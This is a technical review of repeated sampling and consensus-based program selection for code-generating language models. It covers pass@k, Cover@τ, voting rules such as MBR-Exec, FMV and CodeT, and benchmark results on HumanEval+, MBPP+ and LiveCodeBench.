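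Without such tests, the gains can almost vanish. Brown and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of maths problems where no program can check the answer. As the number of samples grew from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried choosing an answer by majority vote and by two methods that used a scoring model, but the best result improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Code is easier to check than these answers because we can at least run it.

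The tests for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues were flaky, meaning they could pass or fail the same code on different runs. For example, some of the model's fixes left items in no fixed order and passed only by chance. Results were similar without the affected issues. On CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems with known Python solutions had tests that rejected at least one of those solutions, often because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs.

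More recent work applies repeated sampling to agents, which issue commands, read the results and correct their own mistakes. Each sample is a complete run, which may involve dozens of steps. In *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on successful runs and tested them on Terminal-Bench 1.0, a set of command-line tasks. Their 32-billion-parameter model, TerminalTraj-32B, solved 35.3% of the tasks on average and had a pass@16 of about 63%.

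TerminalTraj-32B failed all 16 runs on more than a third of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, with a 35.3% chance of success per run, its pass@16 would have been 99.9%. How fast a model's pass@k rises depends on how its successes are spread over the tasks, as well as on its average score. The much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B had a slightly higher average, 37.5%, but its gains faded after four runs, and TerminalTraj-32B overtook it. The models that Wu and colleagues started from all had a pass@16 below 35%.

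### Choosing with imperfect tests

Brown and colleagues used the same tests to choose a program and to grade it, so any wrong program that passed them counted as a success. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used different tests for each step. They sampled programs until one passed the original HumanEval or MBPP tests, which stood in for the incomplete tests a programmer might have, and then graded that program on the larger HumanEval+ or MBPP+ set.

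Wrong programs that pass the weaker tests put a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose that on some problem, 2% of a model's samples are right, 1% are wrong but pass the weaker tests, and the other 97% fail. A program that passes then has a 2/(2 + 1), or two-thirds, chance of being right. With up to 100 attempts, the model submits a right program 63% of the time and a wrong one 32% of the time. With unlimited attempts, these become 67% and 33%. A stronger model that is right 70% of the time on one try stays ahead however many samples the weaker one draws.

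Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 samples per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, from models including GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 and Command families. Weaker models wrote more incorrect programs that passed the tests. Several of these models had an accuracy ceiling below GPT-4o's single-try accuracy, so they could never match it by resampling against those tests.

The share of wrong programs among those submitted also rose with the number of attempts allowed. Each sample is independent of the ones before, but the procedure solves the easy problems within a few attempts. The programs that pass later therefore come mostly from hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

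More attempts can therefore do harm if a program with a hidden bug is worse than no program. Suppose a right program is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −4. If a passing program is right with probability x, submitting it is worth x − 4(1 − x) on average, which is positive only when x is above 80%. With these values, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they show, even when they ignored the cost of computing. With a larger penalty for wrong programs, it could be best not to use the model at all.

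These limits depend more on the tests than on sampling. A small group of problems with poor tests caused most of the effect, and some of the "wrong" programs just handled an ambiguous case, such as an empty list, differently from the reference solution. The rate of wrong programs rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. The limits disappear with a checker that accepts only right answers, such as a program that verifies formal proofs.

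### Measures that require repeated success

Pass@k suits a user who can check every attempt and discard the failures. Someone who runs a coding agent once and relies on the result needs to know how often it succeeds on the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this with Cover@τ, the fraction of problems on which the model's single-sample success rate is at least τ. Cover@0.8, for example, is the fraction of problems that the model solves at least 80% of the time.

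They illustrate it with two imaginary models. Model A has a success rate of 0.5 on every problem. Model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@10 | 99.9% | 50% |
| Cover@0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| Cover@0.8 | 0% | 50% |
| All 10 samples pass | 0.1% | 50% |

Models A and B have the same pass@1. A has a higher pass@k for every k above 1, while B has a higher Cover@τ for every τ above 0.5. A would be more useful with a good set of tests. Without one, B would be more useful, at least to a user who knows which problems it can solve.

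The two measures have an exact relationship. If G(τ) is the model's Cover@τ, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

For one problem with success rate p, G(τ) is 1 up to τ = p and 0 after that, so the integral comes to $1-(1-p)^k$, the original definition. Averaging over problems gives the full result. The factor $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$ shows how much each level of reliability counts. At k = 1 they all count equally. At k = 10, 89% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.2, and at k = 100, more than 99% falls below 0.05. A high pass@100 therefore tells us almost nothing about whether the model solves problems reliably. (Whether it should count as ability at all is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

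The choice of τ can change which model looks best. Dragoi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several reinforcement-learning methods and tested the resulting models on integration problems. GRPO ranked first on pass@1 (59.7%) and Cover@0.2 (66.0%), but third on Cover@0.8 (48.7%), behind a variant called KL-Cov (56.3%). These were maths problems, so the gaps may not be the same size for code.

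A stricter measure requires all k samples to pass. The probability of this on one problem is $p^k$, and the earlier counting argument gives an unbiased estimate, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Unlike pass@k, this measure falls as k grows. Codex solved the problem of adding 1 to a list 90% of the time, but the chance that ten samples all pass is only 35%. On the problem with 10 passes in 200 samples, where pass@100 was 99.9%, the chance that two samples both pass is about 0.2%. Dragoi and colleagues also describe an intermediate measure, G-Pass@k, which requires a chosen share of the k samples to pass. When that share is 100%, it is the same as the all-k measure.

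Even a strong model scores lower when every sample has to pass. If it solves a problem 97% of the time, the chance that five samples all pass is about 86%.

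## How consensus selection chooses a program

Consensus selection chooses a program without using the hidden tests that pass@k relies on. It runs all the samples on the same inputs and submits one whose outputs match those of many others.

Consensus selection adapts self-consistency, an older method for questions with short answers. In self-consistency, a model works through a maths question many times, and the researchers take the most common final answer. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) points out that the reasoning doesn't affect this vote. Two samples agree if they end with the same number, however they got there. To use the same idea for programs, we have to decide what counts as the final answer.

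### Why voting on program text fails

Comparing programs by their text works poorly because two correct programs rarely have the same text. They can use different variable names, loop in a different order or solve the problem another way. Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, based their method on the hypothesis that a code model spreads its probability over many programs that do the same job. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, call this problem by an existing name, "program aliasing".

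In the running example, voting on program text picks the wrong program, A, when there are enough samples, while voting on behaviour counts B and C together and picks one of them.

With real programs, the vote splits much further. Suppose a model writes a correct program 60% of the time, but each correct program can take any of 100,000 equally likely wordings. Among 50 samples, about 30 would be correct, and the chance that any two of them share a wording is below 1%. A wrong program that the model writes word for word 5% of the time would usually appear at least twice, which is enough to win.

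Looser comparisons of text do better. Shi and colleagues also tried submitting the program whose wording overlapped most with the other samples, as measured by BLEU, and they suggest this method when nobody can run the code. Jiang and colleagues standardized variable names and removed comments describing the function before counting matching programs. Their method came within two to three points of the best rule based on running the code, but it can't match a loop with a formula that gives the same result.

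### The procedure

Most consensus methods follow the same steps. In Jiang and colleagues' version, SemanticVote, they are:

1. **Sample the programs.** The model writes 50 programs at a temperature of 0.8, and the software drops any that are not valid Python.
2. **Obtain inputs.** The same model lists ten kinds of input worth trying, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and writes five examples of each. It doesn't have to work out the right outputs.
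3. **Run the programs.** The software runs every program on every input, with a limit of five seconds per run.
4. **Record the outputs.** If a program crashes or runs out of time, the software records the type of error instead. It also rounds decimals to six places, so tiny rounding differences don't separate programs. The 50 results together are the program's "fingerprint".
5. **Group the programs.** Programs with identical fingerprints go in the same group.
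6. **Submit one program.** The software takes the largest group that ran without errors and submits its shortest program. If every group had errors, it uses the largest group overall.

This takes up to 2,500 runs per problem, but generation takes longer. Jiang and colleagues report 10 to 30 seconds for the runs and 90 to 700 seconds for generation.

### Rules for scoring agreement

Shi and colleagues call their rule MBR-Exec. MBR stands for minimum Bayes risk, which means choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss. We don't know the right program, so the other samples stand in for it. For two programs p and q and a set of inputs T, the loss is

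$$\ell(p, q) = \max_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}[p(t) \neq q(t)]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they match, so the loss is 0 if the programs agree on every input and 1 otherwise. MBR-Exec submits the program with the lowest total loss against all the samples, breaking ties in favour of the most probable program. A program that crashes does not match any other program, even one that also crashes.

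A program's total loss is N − g, where g is the number of the N samples, including the program itself, that produce the same outputs. The programs in the largest group therefore have the lowest loss. MBR-Exec amounts to clustering programs by identical outputs. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, also chose among its programs this way.

Clustering gives no credit for partial agreement. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use a softer rule called Functional Majority Voting, or FMV. If $o_{i,k}$ is the output of program i on input k, the program's score is

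$$S(i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[o_{i,k} = o_{j,k}]$$

This score counts a program's matches with every other program on each of the K inputs. Before scoring, FMV discards programs that crash or time out on any input. *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) had already used nearly the same score, divided by the number of inputs, in a system called FunCoder. FunCoder breaks a problem into smaller functions and holds a vote on each, so that a mistake in one function is less likely to spoil the whole program.

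Shi and colleagues use "MBR-Exec" for a rule with an all-or-nothing loss, but Jiang and colleagues use the same name for a rule that adds up matches input by input, as FMV does.

The two kinds of rule can choose different programs. Suppose the task is to count the divisors of a positive integer, including 1 and the number itself. We have seven samples and four inputs, one of which, 0, is outside the problem's range.

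| Program | Input 6 | Input 7 | Input 12 | Input 0 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | −1 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | None | yes |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | no, they leave out the number itself |

Clustering by identical outputs picks programs 5 to 7, the largest group, and gets the problem wrong. The four correct programs are split into smaller groups because they handle 0 in three different ways.

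FMV chooses a correct program. Program 1 scores 13, with four points from its matches with program 2, three each from programs 3 and 4, and one from each of the three wrong programs. Program 2 also scores 13. Each wrong program scores 10, with four points from each of the other two wrong programs and one each from programs 1 and 2.

Small changes to the set-up can reverse these results. If we run the programs only on the input 6, clustering succeeds, because programs 1 to 4 form the largest group. If programs 3 and 4 raise an error on 0 instead of returning a value, FMV discards them. Program 1's score then drops to 7 while the wrong programs stay at 10, so FMV fails. Jiang and colleagues' input-by-input rule keeps programs that crash, so it would still choose program 1 or 2.

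FMV can also fail where clustering succeeds. Suppose three right programs agree on all four inputs. Five wrong programs give the right output on the first input, share the same wrong outputs on the next two, and each give a different wrong output on the last. Clustering picks the right programs because they form a group of three, while each wrong program is in a group of its own. Under FMV, each right program scores 13 and each wrong one scores 15, so FMV picks a wrong program.

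Menet and colleagues treat the hard and soft rules as two ends of one scale. They take the fraction of tests on which two programs agree and raise it to a power s. At s = 1, agreement on 90% of tests counts as 0.9, as in a soft rule. It counts as 0.35 at s = 10 and 0.005 at s = 50, so the weighting approaches the hard, all-or-nothing rule as s grows.

Menet and colleagues also prove that the soft measure is less noisy than the hard one. They compare the two by signal-to-noise ratio, which is a measure's squared average divided by its variance. With m independent tests, the soft measure's ratio is at least m² times as high. For example, suppose two programs agree on 90% of all possible inputs and we test them on ten at random. The soft measure is the fraction of matches, which will usually be close to 0.9, and its ratio is 90. The hard measure is 1 if all ten match, which happens 35% of the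 time, and 0 otherwise. Its ratio is about 0.5.

Low noise doesn't guarantee that a rule ranks the right program first. In Menet and colleagues' experiments, the hard scores followed correctness slightly more closely than the soft ones. They found that soft rules still generally chose better, and they attribute this to the lower noise.

### Rules that use generated tests

CodeT, from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, has the model write complete tests, each with an input and an expected output. It then groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is

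$$\text{score} = (\text{programs in the group}) \times (\text{tests they pass})$$

In the paper's example, the task is to square a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, for a score of 6, and a third program passes four tests on its own, for a score of 4. CodeT submits one of the first two. A rule that just counts the tests each program passes would submit the third.

Suppose we apply CodeT to the divisor table and the model writes four tests that expect 4, 2, 6 and 0. Programs 1 and 2 pass all four, so their group scores 2 × 4 = 8. Programs 3 and 4 fail only the test on 0, so CodeT puts them in one group, although their outputs differ, and that group scores 2 × 3 = 6. The three wrong programs pass only the test on 0, so their group scores 3 × 1 = 3. CodeT therefore correctly chooses the group with programs 1 and 2.

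Now suppose the model makes the same mistake in its tests as in programs 5 to 7, so the expected outputs are 3, 1, 5 and 0. Those three wrong programs score 3 × 4 = 12, and programs 1 and 2 score 2 × 1 = 2. The tests are useful only if the model's errors in writing them differ from its errors in writing programs.

Model-written tests are often wrong. When GPT-3.5 or the small model StableCode wrote tests for its own HumanEval programs, Chen, Tang and colleagues traced a large share of the failures to the tests rather than the programs. FunCoder therefore asks the model only for test inputs. In *CoSPlay*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that only 14.6% of the tests that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote for harder contest problems were initially correct.

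*B4* (Chen, 2024) replaces CodeT's product with a Bayesian calculation. It treats programs and tests as equally open to doubt, makes prior assumptions about how often each is right, and looks for the selection best supported by the table of passes and failures. Chen calls the optimal strategy uncomputable, so B4 approximates it, and the error depends on how accurate the prior assumptions are.

Once those assumptions are fixed, the probability that each program is right can be calculated exactly, but doing so seems to make no practical difference. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) does this calculation under B4's model and compares the resulting choices with B4's own. With the default settings, none of 2,421 choices changed, and none of another 4,035 changed on a separate dataset. Getting a different program would require different assumptions or better tests.

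### What a vote converges to

Two programs count as having the same behaviour if they give the same outputs on all the inputs we try. As the number of samples grows, the share of samples with each behaviour approaches that behaviour's probability, so the behaviour of the largest group converges to the model's most probable behaviour at the chosen temperature. Bertsch and colleagues similarly point out that a vote on exact text estimates the most probable text, while a vote on some feature of the text estimates the most probable value of that feature. In consensus selection, the feature is the program's behaviour.

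A soft vote instead converges to the behaviour with the highest average agreement with all the others. This isn't always the most probable behaviour, as the example with five wrong programs showed.

In the running example, each sample is right with probability 0.6 and all the wrong samples share one behaviour. With 25 votes, the right behaviour wins if it gets at least 13, which has a probability of

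$$\sum_{i=13}^{25} \binom{25}{i}\, 0.6^i\, 0.4^{25-i} \approx 0.85$$

On average, the more probable behaviour leads by 5 votes, with a standard deviation of about 5. With 100 votes, the average lead is 20 and the standard deviation is about 10. The average lead grows in proportion to the number of votes, N, and the standard deviation in proportion to √N, so with enough votes the more probable behaviour wins almost every time.

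The same arithmetic lowers the chance of choosing a right program when the most probable behaviour is wrong. Suppose that on another problem the model writes a right program with probability 0.35, makes one particular mistake with probability 0.45, and makes some other error, different each time, with probability 0.20. This table gives the chance of submitting a right program on each problem, with ties broken at random, and pass@k for the second problem.

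| Samples | Vote, running example | Vote, shared mistake | Pass@k, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 35% | 35% |
| 25 | 85% | 29% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 98% | 13% | over 99.9% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 1% | over 99.9% |

With 400 samples for the second problem, at least one is almost certainly correct. The vote still fails 99% of the time, because about 180 samples share the same mistake and only about 140 are correct. Submitting one sample at random would succeed about 35% of the time.

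This behaviour is worse than that of the imperfect selectors in *Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (Farinhas, Li and Martins, 2024), none of which does worse than random choice. A vote can do worse than random because it favours common answers, whether or not they are right. The paper shows that a selector can beat random choice and still make errors however many samples we draw. Suppose each sample is wrong with probability ε, and the selector's chance of picking a sample falls linearly from the best sample to the worst. Its error rate then levels off at ε², which is 16% when ε = 0.4.

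On easy benchmarks, the largest group wins most votes by a wide margin. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, SemanticVote produced an average of only 1.2 to 1.5 groups per problem, and the largest group held 38 to 48 of the 50 programs.

### When the right behaviour wins

Chen, Zhang and colleagues say CodeT assumes that the model draws its programs and tests independently and that two wrong programs rarely agree by chance. Hu and colleagues try to prove that voting works under similar conditions. In their method, CoSPlay, a model writes programs and tests and uses each to improve the other over several rounds. A vote then breaks ties among the programs that pass the most tests.

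Their proposition covers that final vote. Let α be the probability that a program entering the vote is right, and let R be the number of random inputs. For each wrong program, they assume that no single output comes up with probability above some β < 1 when the input is random. (A program that always returns 0 would violate this.) They then conclude that the right list of outputs is more probable than any wrong list by at least

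$$\alpha - (1 - \alpha)\beta^R$$

Since $\beta^R$ shrinks towards zero as we add inputs, the right behaviour should eventually win however small α is, provided it is above zero.

The shared mistake is a counterexample to this conclusion. With α = 0.35, β = 0.5 and ten inputs, the formula gives the right behaviour a lead of at least 0.349, but the right behaviour actually trails by 0.10. The proof fixes a wrong list of outputs in advance and relies on a wrong program being very unlikely to produce that list on newly drawn inputs. But in a real vote, every program runs on the same inputs, so copies of one wrong program always agree, no matter how many inputs we try.

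A vote by identical outputs works if the right behaviour is more probable than any single wrong behaviour, even without a majority. A right behaviour with a probability of 0.30 still wins a large enough vote if the other 0.70 is spread over wrong behaviours that each have less than 0.30. Dispersed errors therefore matter a lot, because the method can fail when errors concentrate on one wrong behaviour.

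If a problem's description is ambiguous, a model may misread it the same way in most samples. Running those programs can't reveal the mistake, because they all correctly implement the wrong reading. Menet and colleagues measured a related effect by letting a model revise its programs using test results. Using model-written tests instead of the benchmark's own lowered the final score by 31 points on BigCodeBenchHard and by 16 on a set of quantum-computing problems. The difference was close to zero on LeetCode problems, whose descriptions usually include worked examples.

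Worked examples also help a vote directly. In *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) discard programs that fail the examples in the problem statement before grouping the rest. With ten samples per problem, this cut the number of cases where the largest group was mostly wrong from 64 to 35 on HumanEval+ and from 151 to 78 on LiveCodeBench.

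Some wrong groups still won after this filter. Cho and colleagues looked at 8,969 cases, across seven models, where at least two samples were right. In 5.6% of them, either the largest group contained mostly wrong programs, or it contained a right program but the method submitted a wrong one. That figure excludes cases with fewer than two right samples, where a vote has little chance of choosing a right program.

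Other experiments suggest that these errors are systematic. Jiang and colleagues counted 119 selection failures across 18 combinations of model, thinking level and benchmark. The failures occurred on only 52 problems, 34 of which recurred in at least two combinations. When Launer and colleagues trained a model to match its own consensus, its samples often agreed on wrong solutions, so the training rewarded those too.

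If a wrong program matches the right one on every input we try, both go in the same group. That makes the group larger, but the program we submit from it may be wrong. Cho and colleagues use a solver that analyses two programs and searches for an input on which they differ, instead of trying a fixed list of inputs. In one LiveCodeBench problem, all ten samples passed the public examples, but the solver found two that differed on the list [0, 0, −1], where one correctly returned 0 and the other returned 1. If the search finds no difference within its time limit, the method treats the programs as equivalent.

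Inputs can also separate programs that belong in the same group, as 0 did in the divisor example. Cho and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the solver any input limits stated in the problem. On LiveCodeBench, this made pairwise comparisons of programs more accurate but hardly changed how often the method chose a correct program.

The convergence argument assumes that each program is drawn independently from the model. CoSPlay's programs no longer meet this condition when they reach the vote, because in each round the model uses a chosen test to repair every program that fails it. A wrong test can push many programs towards the same mistake. Hu and colleagues try to prevent this by choosing a test that most programs already pass, and by replacing the most suspicious of the tests that only a few pass.

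### What each rule needs besides the samples

All of these methods need somewhere safe to run code. When Shi and colleagues couldn't safely run commands for Bash, a language for controlling a computer, they compared the commands' wording instead. Beyond that, the methods use quite different information:

| Method | Source of inputs | Expected outputs | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBR-Exec (on MBPP) | first benchmark test | none in the vote; one test is in the prompt | token probabilities, for ties |
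| FMV | all benchmark tests | none | none |
| SemanticVote | the model | none | none |
| FunCoder | the model | none | the model's division into smaller functions |
| CodeT | the model | written by the model | none |
| Cho and colleagues' method | solver | examples in the problem statement | stated limits on inputs |
| CoSPlay | the model | written by the model | repairs based on test results |

The benchmark's test inputs don't include the answers, but their authors chose them to expose mistakes. Launer and colleagues used them so that poor inputs wouldn't affect their comparison of voting rules, and they note that a model can write inputs when none are available. Shi and colleagues' MBPP prompt includes one complete test, mainly to tell the model what to call its function, but the test also gives the right output for one input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed all worked examples from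 the problem descriptions before asking for programs or tests.

Some methods also use a language model to judge the programs. GenCluster, which Launer and colleagues use as a comparison, groups programs by their outputs and then runs a tournament in which a judge model compares programs from different groups. The largest group doesn't automatically win, so a good judge could select a correct program that a vote would reject. The tournament needs extra model calls for every problem, while FMV needs only CPU time once it has the programs and inputs.

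## What experiments found when consensus was compared with greedy decoding

Reported gains from consensus range from below zero to nearly 20 points, partly because papers use different selection rules, problems and baselines. Some papers compare the vote with a greedy answer, and others compare it with an average sample.

### The first results, in 2022

Shi and colleagues tested MBR-Exec with an early version of Codex. In the Spider benchmark, the model writes SQL queries to answer questions about a database. It scored 50.8% with greedy decoding and 48.5% with single random samples at a temperature of 0.3. A vote among 25 samples scored 63.6%. On MBPP the vote scored 58.2%, also well above both baselines.

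Both baselines are averages over many prompts, each of which showed the model three worked examples. The vote pooled answers from several prompts, so it had an advantage besides random sampling. Shi and colleagues also held a vote among 25 greedy answers, each to a different prompt, and it scored 62.1% on Spider and 56.0% on MBPP. On Spider, this vote scored 11.3 points higher than the average greedy answer without any random sampling, and random sampling added only 1.5 points more.

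He and colleagues saw something similar on LiveCodeBench with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They generated 18 programs with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial programs at each step and involves no randomness. Selecting among these raised the score from 29.4% to 36.6%, compared with 38.9% for 18 random samples. Voting requires varied answers, but they don't have to come from random sampling.

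Some of the gain on Spider came just from running the code. Shi and colleagues also tried discarding the queries that failed to run and submitting the most probable of the rest, and this method scored higher than MBR-Exec at every sample size.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared CodeT with plain clustering by outputs on HumanEval, using 100 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.8.

| Model | Greedy | Clustering | CodeT |
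|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | 55.1% | 65.8% |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0% | 41.6% | 50.2% |
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5% | 39.6% | 44.5% |
| CodeGen-Mono-16B | 29.7% | 27.3% | 36.7% |
| InCoder-6B | 16.4% | 17.7% | 20.6% |

The paper's main text describes its baseline as the usual pass@k estimate from random samples, but according to an appendix, the pass@1 figures come from greedy decoding. The table is therefore a comparison with greedy answers.

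Clustering lowered CodeGen-Mono's scores, including on MBPP, where the score fell from 42.4% to 41.0%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to trivial programs, such as ones that return 0 or an empty string whatever the input. These programs produce matching outputs, so they can form the largest group. CodeT mostly avoids this problem because trivial programs pass few of the generated tests.

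CodeT's gain depended heavily on the tests. CodeGen-Mono's CodeT score rose from 36.7% to 47.7% when tests written by the stronger code-davinci-002 replaced its own. The researchers had removed worked examples from the problem descriptions. Restoring them barely changed code-davinci-002's greedy score (47.6%) but raised its CodeT score from 65.8% to 74.8%, as the model could now copy correct examples into its tests. Leaving the examples in would have made the gain over greedy decoding look like 27 points instead of 19.

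On harder problems, one correct example could help more than consensus. When each CodeContests problem included an example, code-davinci-002 scored 1.0% with greedy decoding. Drawing 1,000 samples, discarding those that failed the example and picking one of the rest at random raised this to 9.9%. Picking with CodeT instead of at random gave 9.6%.

### One experiment with both baselines

Most later papers report either a greedy baseline or an average one. *DOCE* (Li, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports both for CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, with 50 samples per problem. It also separates the effect of voting from that of running the example tests that come with each problem.

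| Procedure | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sample | 30.2% | 41.9% | 13.3% |
| Greedy | 39.0% | 44.8% | 13.4% |
| Vote | 49.5% | 57.8% | 23.7% |
| Discard failures on example tests | 59.7% | 60.8% | 29.6% |
| Discard failures, then vote | 70.1% | 69.3% | 38.7% |
| Oracle | 76.2% | 72.0% | 44.1% |

On HumanEval+, the vote scored 19.3 points higher than the average sample but only 10.5 points higher than the greedy answer. The samples were drawn at an unusually high temperature of 1.6, which probably lowered their average. On LiveCodeBench, where the temperature was 1.2, the greedy and average scores were almost the same, so the vote scored about ten points higher than either.

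On all three benchmarks, discarding programs that failed the example tests helped more than voting, and doing both came close to the oracle. The example tests provide correct answers, which voting does not use. The greedy prompt included the same examples, but greedy decoding produced only one program, so there was no alternative if it failed. The 31-point gap between greedy decoding and the full procedure on HumanEval+ therefore combines the effects of making more attempts, measuring agreement among them, and checking them against known answers.

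The vote also had the advantage of running the programs on the inputs of the grading tests. Li and colleagues found that, with the example filter in place, about 20 of these inputs were enough for HumanEval+ and five for MBPP+.

### Three Gemini models

Jiang and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison on recent models. They tested three Gemini models at three thinking levels on two benchmarks, for a total of 18 configurations. The table shows the greedy score, the score of the first random sample that was valid Python, and the score of their voting rule, SemanticVote.

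| Model and thinking level | HumanEval+: greedy | First valid | Vote | MBPP+: greedy | First valid | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Pro, low | 93.9 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
| 3.1 Pro, medium | 93.9 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 96.6 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| 3.1 Pro, high | 93.9 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 96.6 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| 3 Flash, low | 95.7 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 95.2 |
| 3 Flash, medium | 95.7 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 95.2 | 92.6 | 91.8 |
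| 3 Flash, high | 95.7 | 96.3 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| 3.1 Flash Lite, low | 75.6 | 90.9 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 90.7 |
| 3.1 Flash Lite, medium | 75.6 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 75.6 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 91.5 |

The greedy scores repeat because they come from one run per model. The first-valid scores on HumanEval+ repeat for the same reason, but on MBPP+ the researchers drew new samples at each thinking level.

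The vote beat greedy decoding in nine of the 18 configurations, tied in three and lost in six. The only large gains were for Flash Lite on HumanEval+, the opening example, where the first valid sample accounts for most of the gain.

On MBPP+, Flash Lite's greedy score was about the same as its sampled scores, so greedy decoding did not hurt the model in general. Something about HumanEval+ must have caused the low greedy score there, possibly the output format. The prompt asked for only the body of the function, without its first line or any Markdown formatting. A greedy answer that broke these rules would fail, while the sampling procedure could skip an invalid program and take the next one. Jiang and colleagues don't break down the greedy failures, so this explanation is a guess.

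On MBPP+, where the first-valid scores are more reliable, voting added almost nothing. The vote beat the first valid sample in two configurations, tied in two and lost in five, and on average it scored 0.3 points lower. (Weighted voting, another of the rules they tested, did beat the first valid sample for Flash Lite, by about half a point.)

Greedy decoding beat consensus most clearly with Flash at medium and high thinking, by 3.4 and 4.2 points. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the sampling temperature of 0.8, which makes each program a little worse but adds variety. But the samples at low thinking used the same temperature, and the first valid one scored 95.5%. At the higher thinking levels, the first valid sample scored almost three points lower. The paper doesn't give the thinking level of the stored greedy run. If it was low, the comparison mostly shows that Flash did worse on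 these problems with more thinking. Voting accounts for the remaining loss of 0.8 to 1.9 points.

### When the vote rejected a correct program

Across the nine configurations on each benchmark, generation failures averaged 2.8% of problems on HumanEval+ and 3.9% on MBPP+, while selection failures averaged 1.8% and 2.7%. A perfect selector would therefore have gained only two or three points over SemanticVote. Flash Lite at low thinking had at least one correct program for 93.9% of HumanEval+ problems, three points above the score of its first valid sample.

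Greedy decoding had the right answer in 88 of the 119 selection failures. This count covers only problems where the vote failed, and it includes some repeats, since the same problem can fail at all three thinking levels while the stored greedy answer stays the same. Over all 18 configurations, the vote solved about 70 more problems than greedy decoding, counting a problem once for each configuration. Without Flash Lite on HumanEval+, the vote solved about 15 fewer than greedy decoding.

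In the failures, the largest group contained an average of 25.6 of the 50 programs, compared with 38 to 48 normally, so a close vote is a warning sign. One could use the greedy answer instead in such cases, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test this.

The choice of inputs mattered much more than the choice of voting rule, which made no significant difference as long as the rule could handle errors. In a separate test of Flash at medium thinking, on 142 HumanEval+ problems with 100 samples each, three voting rules scored 96.5 to 97.9% on inputs the model had written category by category, 88.7 to 89.4% on random inputs, and 85.9 to 86.6% on only the examples in the problem description.

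The last two results are well below the 96.3% that Flash's first valid sample scored on the full benchmark, so voting on poor inputs can be worse than not voting. One possible reason is that a few easy inputs leave correct and subtly wrong programs in the same group. SemanticVote then submits the shortest program, which may be short because it leaves out a special case.

One form of voting did much worse than greedy decoding in all 18 configurations, scoring 39% to 77%. It discards every program that raises an error on any input and then counts identical sets of outputs. The model sometimes writes inputs that the problem doesn't allow, and a correct program may crash on them. If every program crashes on at least one input, none is left to submit.

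### Contest problems

Strong models have little room to improve on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, but more on LiveCodeBench. In tests by Launer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, solved 30.8% of LiveCodeBench problems with an average sample, 41.2% with a vote among 64 samples, and 48.9% with oracle selection. The vote closed a little over half of the gap between the average sample and the oracle.

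The paper doesn't report results for greedy decoding, so the 10.4-point gain is not measured against it. The gain also depends on the benchmark's own test inputs. The samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.6, where greedy and average scores may be close, though WizardCoder-CodeLlama's two scores were far apart even at 0.2.

Cho and colleagues also used the average sample as their baseline. They drew ten samples per problem from each of seven open models, and their method raised the mean score from 75.4% to 82.6% on HumanEval+ and from 56.5% to 64.7% on a set of 438 LiveCodeBench problems. Without the step that discards programs that fail the problem's own examples, the gains fell from 7.2 points to 2.8 on HumanEval+ and from 8.2 to 4.2 on LiveCodeBench.

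The examples mattered most for weak models. Llama-3.1-8B solved 12.7% of the LiveCodeBench problems with an average sample, 17.8% with the vote alone and 25.6% with the vote and the examples, close to its oracle score of 27.4%. The same three figures for Qwen3-14B were 83.0%, 83.8% and 85.4%.

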